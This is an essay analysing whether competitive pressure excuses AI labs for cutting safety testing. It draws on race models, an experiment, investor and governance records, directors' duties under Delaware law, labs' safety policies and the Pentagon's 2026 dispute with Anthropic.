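*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

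Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The two-lab game gives the same result if each lab would lose 700 in a catastrophe. If both skip testing, each can expect to lose 20, but a lab that tested alone could expect to lose 28.

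This helps to explain why executives who fear AI go on building it, but "may as well" is much weaker than "must", because the firm is only choosing a bad gamble over a slightly worse one. In the model, a firm also has a reason to leave the race. If having fewer firms makes the race safer, a firm can make it safer by merging with a rival, as long as the merged firm inherits the departing firm's staff and computers and no new firm takes its place.

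The finding that more firms make a race more dangerous depends on the model's assumptions. Polborn, who co-wrote the paper with that finding, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier model, presented in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless, possibly because each has a smaller chance of winning and so will accept less risk. A regulator would need to know which model's assumptions are closer to the real industry before deciding whether to encourage mergers.

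*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Evenly matched firms can both pause if they are only slightly past that point, but they race once they are far enough past it. The model also has an outcome in which both firms always race, which even very fast progress in safety research does not rule out.

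When a pause and a race are both possible outcomes, which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, and each would prefer that to catching a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave to chase a rabbit has a reason to leave first. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, the hunters would all cooperate if they were sure the others would too. A lab in this position is pressed by its own distrust as well as by its rivals, and it may be able to relieve some of that pressure by talking to them.

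### An experiment with paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a test of how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, participants chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5.

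Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, each won 50.

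A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and its members did choose Unsafe more often.

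The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high in that case. The pattern was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. They caution that these patterns do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

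The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to have been reversed.

The rules may explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% deterred players so little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe once, which carried a setback risk of only 10%. In the group with a 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more on average than two who always chose Safe, so they did not face a dilemma in which everyone would prefer to hold back.

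A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to endanger the public, which is the main moral question for Lab A. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. The experiment does suggest that some people copy a rival's risks, which means they would take more risks against a reckless rival than against a careful one. But the prize was only £2, so they were hardly forced to copy their rival.

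### How much it matters to be first

In the two-lab game, the winner takes everything. Suppose a lead instead wears off soon, so the first lab gets 60 and the other gets 40, and each lab still loses 500 in a catastrophe. A now does better by testing, whatever B does. If B tests, A's expected payoff is 45 from testing and 40 from skipping; if B skips, it is 20 from testing and 0 from skipping. This removes the dilemma, even though the labs still compete and a lab that skips the tests still beats one that runs them.

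Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the competition between the United States and China is more like this second game. They argue that it has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. A country that races ahead may therefore speed up its rival.

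They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They also doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a permanent lead, because hardware and electricity would limit progress. This is probably the most disputed part of their case. RAND, a research organisation, describes a continuing disagreement between those who expect rivals to catch up with whoever builds AGI first and those who think the leader might stay ahead permanently. Rendall and colleagues suggest that early self-improvement may already be visible, since AI agents now do so much of the engineering.

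Even if Arbel and Tokson are right about countries, companies may be under more pressure than their argument suggests. They point out that customers switch easily between AI models. This makes a lead less valuable, but also means a lab can lose its customers within months. When knowledge leaks to rivals, second place could become safer for a government even as a company's position becomes more precarious.

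A mistaken belief in the race can still put people under real pressure. Colburn's bank manager acted non-voluntarily even though the robber's gun was empty, and a minister who sincerely believes that second place means subjugation is in a similar position. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as aggression, and that such talk can give labs that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". A lab that has spent years telling the public that the winner will take everything has a weak excuse if it says it believed this, because, unlike the bank manager, it helped spread the belief.

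### Whether everyone can have the same excuse

Suppose every lab in an industry skips its tests and says the others forced it to. If racing ahead coerces rivals, every lab is both a victim and a coercer, and none can consistently accuse the others without admitting that it coerced them too. If the labs made no threats, most theories imply that none of them coerced the others, so none can complain of having been coerced.

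The competitors might still all have an excuse, because one person's excuse doesn't invalidate another's. If two hikers meet in the dark and each reasonably mistakes the other for an attacker, both may be excused for striking. A serious harm with nobody to blame is awkward, but that doesn't prove that somebody must be to blame.

Unlike the hikers, the labs have months or years to think and talk. Excusing them would also help to keep the pressure going, which excusing the hikers would not. In the earlier game in which a catastrophe costs each lab 500, a regulator could fine any lab 40 for skipping its tests. Skipping would then give A 40 instead of 80 if B tests, and −40 instead of 0 if B skips. Testing would give A 45 if B tests and −20 if B skips, so A would test, and so would B. If the regulator instead excused every lab that had been under pressure, both would skip, and each could truthfully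 say that the other had put it under pressure.

This gives regulators a reason to reject the excuse, but it doesn't settle how much the labs deserve blame before any such fine exists. That depends partly on what each lab did about the race. Jervis observed that in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would give up its ability to exploit the other if the other did the same. A lab in such a dilemma should therefore welcome a rule that binds every lab, because it would get 45 instead of 0. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab that lobbies against such a rule may have good objections to its details, but it may also prefer the race because it expects to win.

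Pressure may excuse a lab for not stopping alone, but it is a much weaker excuse for not trying to stop together with the others. The labs could all test, unlike Cohen's prisoners, who could not all leave their room.

People under pressure easily overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and it concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built one. Bessent's argument against pausing likewise leaves out the case in which both sides pause.

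An agreement would need to be enforced, because at a cost of 500, each lab that had promised to test could still raise its result from 45 to 80 by cheating. The United States and China would have to monitor each other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, which would make limits on development much harder to check.

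They think joint research on safety might succeed even if other agreements fail. It would help if it made all models less dangerous and the labs behaved as before, but the labs might respond by testing less. Suppose research halved every risk in the game. Before the research, two labs that each counted a cost of 2,000 would both have tested, whatever the other did. Afterwards, each would do better by skipping the tests if it expected the other to run them (60 against 40). The research would therefore need to come with some way to make sure the labs kept testing.

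Some joint restraint could begin with a single firm. In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A cautious government laboratory could have a similar effect. In the two-lab game, by contrast, a lab that counts a cost of 500 would take advantage of a rival that promised to test. Lab A can't tell from its own fear of losing which model describes its rivals, but it could announce that it will finish its tests, let outsiders check that it has, and see whether Lab B slows down.

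## What company records show about investors, directors' duties and staff

Some AI labs have had funders much like Lab A's, who attached a condition and a date to their money. Filings, charters, contracts and safety policies show what investors, employees and a government have demanded of the labs, roughly what the labs stood to lose by refusing, and how far the labs have restricted their own choices.

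### Money with a deadline

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and according to news reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

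OpenAI had no claim to this money before it accepted the terms, so both proposals were offers rather than threats, whether they are compared with what OpenAI could expect or with what the investors owed it. Once it had signed, an investor who held back money after a missed deadline would only have been enforcing the contract. OpenAI would still have had $20 billion from the second deal. It might have had to cut its plans sharply, but it would have had an acceptable alternative.

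The deadline left OpenAI some choice about its structure. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It restructured on that basis in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. The investors evidently preferred a less attractive structure to no deal.

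Investors can also influence a company before they have bought anything. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify its October 2025 agreement with them. OpenAI would then be giving up a safeguard to get a better price, although nobody had threatened it.

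OpenAI has also put pressure on others. Reuters reported that OpenAI asked investors in its 2024 round not to back five rival start-ups, including Anthropic. This resembles the funder in Zimmerman's theory who talks other investors out of supporting Lab A, except that OpenAI did not then offer its rivals money on harsh terms. The request can't have hurt Anthropic much, since it raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary.

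The reported conditions on OpenAI's money concerned its corporate form, not the release of a model. Amazon's terms with Anthropic might be closer to the funder's. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile of the company by the investment site Augment, puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion and says that some instalments depend on milestones. Delaying a model could cost Anthropic an instalment if the milestones are sales targets, but probably not if they concern data centre construction.

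### Shareholders who can't outvote the founders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before their first public sale of shares. It describes an unusual division of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

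Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If no majority of them agrees on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, so a split among the founders could give investors real influence.

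This arrangement makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that its shareholders would replace a board that spent six more months on testing. Investors had more power before the offering, when, according to Fortune, a supermajority of them could effectively end the trust arrangement. But the new structure doesn't guarantee caution. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

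The founders have financial motives of their own. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would give the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the remaining 20% would still be worth a great deal of money. If they hurried to protect that wealth, they would be doing so by choice.

Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares, which would lower the share price, make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' pay. How much this matters depends on how badly the company needs new money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026,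 so operating costs were about $17.6 billion. At that rate, $131 billion would last almost two years even with no revenue.

A six-month delay to one model would do far less damage than that, because customers could keep paying for the older ones. If the delay halved Anthropic's revenue for two quarters, the company would lose about $17 billion, or 13% of its cash. It would survive, though the loss would be severe.

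Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity are a stronger reason to hurry. Rijo reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to almost $90 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has to grow quickly to pay such bills, which leaves it less time for testing.

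However, Anthropic chose to sign these contracts. A supplier that expects payment is not threatening Anthropic, any more than a bank threatens a borrower by expecting the next instalment. Anthropic could reply that computing capacity is scarce and that its rivals would have bought whatever it did not. That may be true, but then the relevant choice is the one it made when it signed. A board that foresaw the pressure could have bought less, or negotiated a right to postpone or resell some of the capacity.

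As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and says its business will lose to competitors if it fails. He also concludes that the company will not slow down by itself and wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. The losses at issue are ordinary business losses. They could be large, but a company with $131 billion in the bank would struggle to justify calling them ruinous in the short term.

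### What directors owe shareholders

Most of the leading American labs, or their parent companies, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives directors wide discretion, although executives sometimes suggest that the law obliges them to put profit first. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the decision, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, not whether it was wise.

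A board could easily find such a purpose for six months of testing, because a dangerous model might bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers. It could also cite Anthropic's own S-1 filing. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns there that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

*eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010) is the modern Delaware case usually cited for a duty to profit. eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, which ran most of its classified ads for free. After eBay launched a competing site, Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, who were also directors, adopted measures to dilute eBay's stake and stop it from buying more. They said they were protecting Craigslist's community-minded culture. The judge struck down most of the measures and refused to let them be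 justified by a policy that openly "seeks not to maximize the economic value of a for-profit Delaware corporation".

That sentence would worry a board that announced it did not care about its shareholders' money. But the dispute was about defences aimed at one shareholder, and judges examine such defences more strictly than ordinary business decisions. The court did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements. A board that delays a model to protect the company's long-term value is in a much safer legal position than the Craigslist directors were.

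Delaware law can even push directors towards caution. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who never asked about the safety of a powerful AI model might face a similar claim.

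Anthropic's directors have still more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of these corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that at least some people of sound judgment would approve.

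The statute permits caution but does little to enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A member of the public endangered by an untested model cannot sue under this provision.

OpenAI's main business also became a public benefit corporation in 2025, but the attorneys general obtained stricter terms. According to the terms published by Delaware's attorney general, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. OpenAI's directors therefore can't cite a duty to shareholders as a reason to release a model they think is unsafe.

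Directors who are legally free to slow down could still lose their jobs for doing so, since shareholders can usually replace a cautious board. But at several of the leading labs, outside investors could not remove the people in charge even if they all agreed to. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

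### Staff who can leave

Employees can overrule a board that shareholders have no power to remove. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

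The employees made a demand and threatened a penalty if the directors refused, and the directors gave in. That fits Nozick's conditions for coercion better than competition from a rival that makes no demands or threats. Wertheimer would probably disagree, because employees are entitled to resign and owed the board no further work. The directors could also have refused. According to the letter, they had told senior managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

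The episode is weak evidence that staff force labs to race. The employees wanted their chief executive back, and many may also have wanted to protect their planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter did not ask for faster releases. But the episode shows that the legal power to appoint and dismiss executives can be of little use if nearly everyone else walks out, a problem Anthropic's trust could also face.

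Staff can also press a lab to be more cautious. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over similar worries in 2026. If enough of Lab A's engineers threatened to resign over an untested release, the board could use the same argument about losing staff to justify waiting.

Competitors' pay offers are a more regular source of pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired the engineer Ruoming Pang from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are extremely generous to the people who receive them. The employer's loss is an ordinary one, like losing a customer, because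 Meta does not promise to stop recruiting if the employer releases its next model early.

The offers can still push a lab to hurry, since employees who hold its shares have less reason to stay when it falls behind. But labs respond differently. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's individual offers, because he thought it unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally good colleague. Anthropic evidently thought it could manage without some of its staff.

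### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

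Similar clauses existed before this one, though journalists treated it as new. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed for substantially looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was going ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

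Nobody demanded these clauses, which set out in advance when the limits a company has set for itself in its safety policy will stop applying. The companies also give justifications rather than excuses. OpenAI's clause requires a judgment that the adjustment adds little danger, and the size of its lost sales would have no bearing on that judgment.

These clauses apply only when a rival's safeguards are weak, so they don't allow Lab A to skip its tests because a careful competitor will be ready sooner. By the standard of OpenAI's 2018 charter, Lab A should even help the careful rival. Felstead quotes the charter's promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AI of general human ability before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

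Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another critical commentary, notes that the company replaced the pledge with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Time reported that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise gives a lab less reason to stop when it is behind, which is when it will feel the most pressure.

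The commentaries link the retreat to money. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says it was worth $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. This timing counts against the idea that Anthropic was too poor to keep its promise, since it dropped the pledge only after it had become rich. Anthropic could answer that a pause would have done a small company little harm because it had few customers to lose. The timing doesn't show that any investor asked for the change.

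Labs could relieve some of this pressure by agreeing to stop together, but they worry about competition law. Felstead lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold as one possible form of cooperation. He also lists restrictions on output among the legal problems that cooperation raises. He argues that fear of prosecution may deter labs even if the fear is mistaken. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on this in 2024. Still, some cooperation is evidently possible. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies, including those two and Google, share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

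### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The clearest threat to a lab came from its own government. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PPC Land, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him four days to accept the department's terms, though Amodei told CBS News that it was three.

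Anthropic said in a public statement that the department had threatened to remove the company's models from military systems, label it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop the restrictions. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The department still made a demand, set a deadline and threatened a penalty, which is what Schelling called compellence.

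Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 4 March the company received a letter confirming the label. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would challenge the label in court.

Whether the threats were wrongful is still in dispute. The threat to remove Anthropic's models was probably legitimate taken alone, because a customer may normally stop buying, much as Gallaher could stop giving credit to CTN. The supply chain risk label is harder to judge. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds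 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would. The court's answer matters under Wertheimer's theory because he uses a moral baseline. Nozick would call the proposal a threat either way, but would not say the department coerced Anthropic into dropping its restrictions, since Anthropic kept them.

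Anthropic published the policy without its pause commitment on the same day, 24 February. It dropped a safeguard that nobody is known to have threatened it over, and kept two others in defiance of the government. Anthropic still had a choice despite an explicit threat from a very powerful government, so a lab that says it had no choice because of rivals who made no threat needs to explain why they were harder to resist. These decisions don't prove that competitive pressure was weaker than the Pentagon's, because the company may have expected to lose more by pausing than by losing military contracts, and its refusal may have impressed other customers.

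The table sorts the main kinds of pressure and shows what the lab could have done to avoid the loss.

| Pressure | Kind | How the lab could avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding terms, 2024 and 2025 | Offer | Change its corporate form |
| Anthropic's computing contracts | Self-imposed constraint | Earn or raise enough to pay |
| OpenAI employees' letter, 2023 | Threat to do something lawful | Reinstate Altman and resign |
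| Meta's pay offers | Offer to the engineer, ordinary loss to the employer | Pay more or accept departures |
| A rival's faster launch | Ordinary loss | Launch sooner or keep customers in other ways |
| Safety policies with exceptions for rivals | Self-imposed constraint that the lab may relax | No outside penalty to avoid |
| The Pentagon's ultimatum, 2026 | Threat | Drop two restrictions on use |

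Neither threat demanded the early release of a model. The pressure to move quickly comes mostly from ordinary losses and the labs' own commitments.

### What companies choose to disclose

A lab may have received threats it never made public. It also has reasons to describe its position differently to different audiences. In March 2026, Amodei told customers that the supply chain label did not affect the vast majority of them. Nolan reports that in October the company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. Both statements may be true, but the first was meant to reassure customers and the second to protect the company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders.

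A company that leaves a danger out of its share prospectus may have to compensate investors, so it lists nearly everything that could go wrong, including competition. Prospectuses are therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a company is under. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. Those risks matter here because a claim of lesser evil depends on them, and the filing contains much less about how haste might harm the public than about how delay might harm shareholders.

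Companies can gain by seeming compelled when they speak to the public or to regulators. Seeming compelled makes a broken promise look less like a choice and supports requests for subsidies, looser competition law or rules that bind their rivals. They may also be telling the truth, as the Staffordshire potters probably were when they asked Parliament to limit working hours.

Independent research has not yet established how much competition weakens AI companies' ethics teams. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and argues that competition weakens these teams by shortening reviews and leaving the teams without the authority to stop a release. This is plausible, and he accepts that some organisations resist the pressure. But all four companies face intense competition, and he relied on governance documents, public statements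 and reports. Without a comparison with companies under less pressure, he can't separate the effect of competition from other causes, since a company with no rivals might also ignore its ethics team.

Documents that a company wrote before it made its decision would be better evidence. If Lab A's board had received a forecast of what six months of testing would cost, a list of other ways to raise money and a record of who had demanded what, outsiders could check whether the lab had an acceptable alternative. A board that never asked for such a forecast could hardly have known that the lab had no choice.
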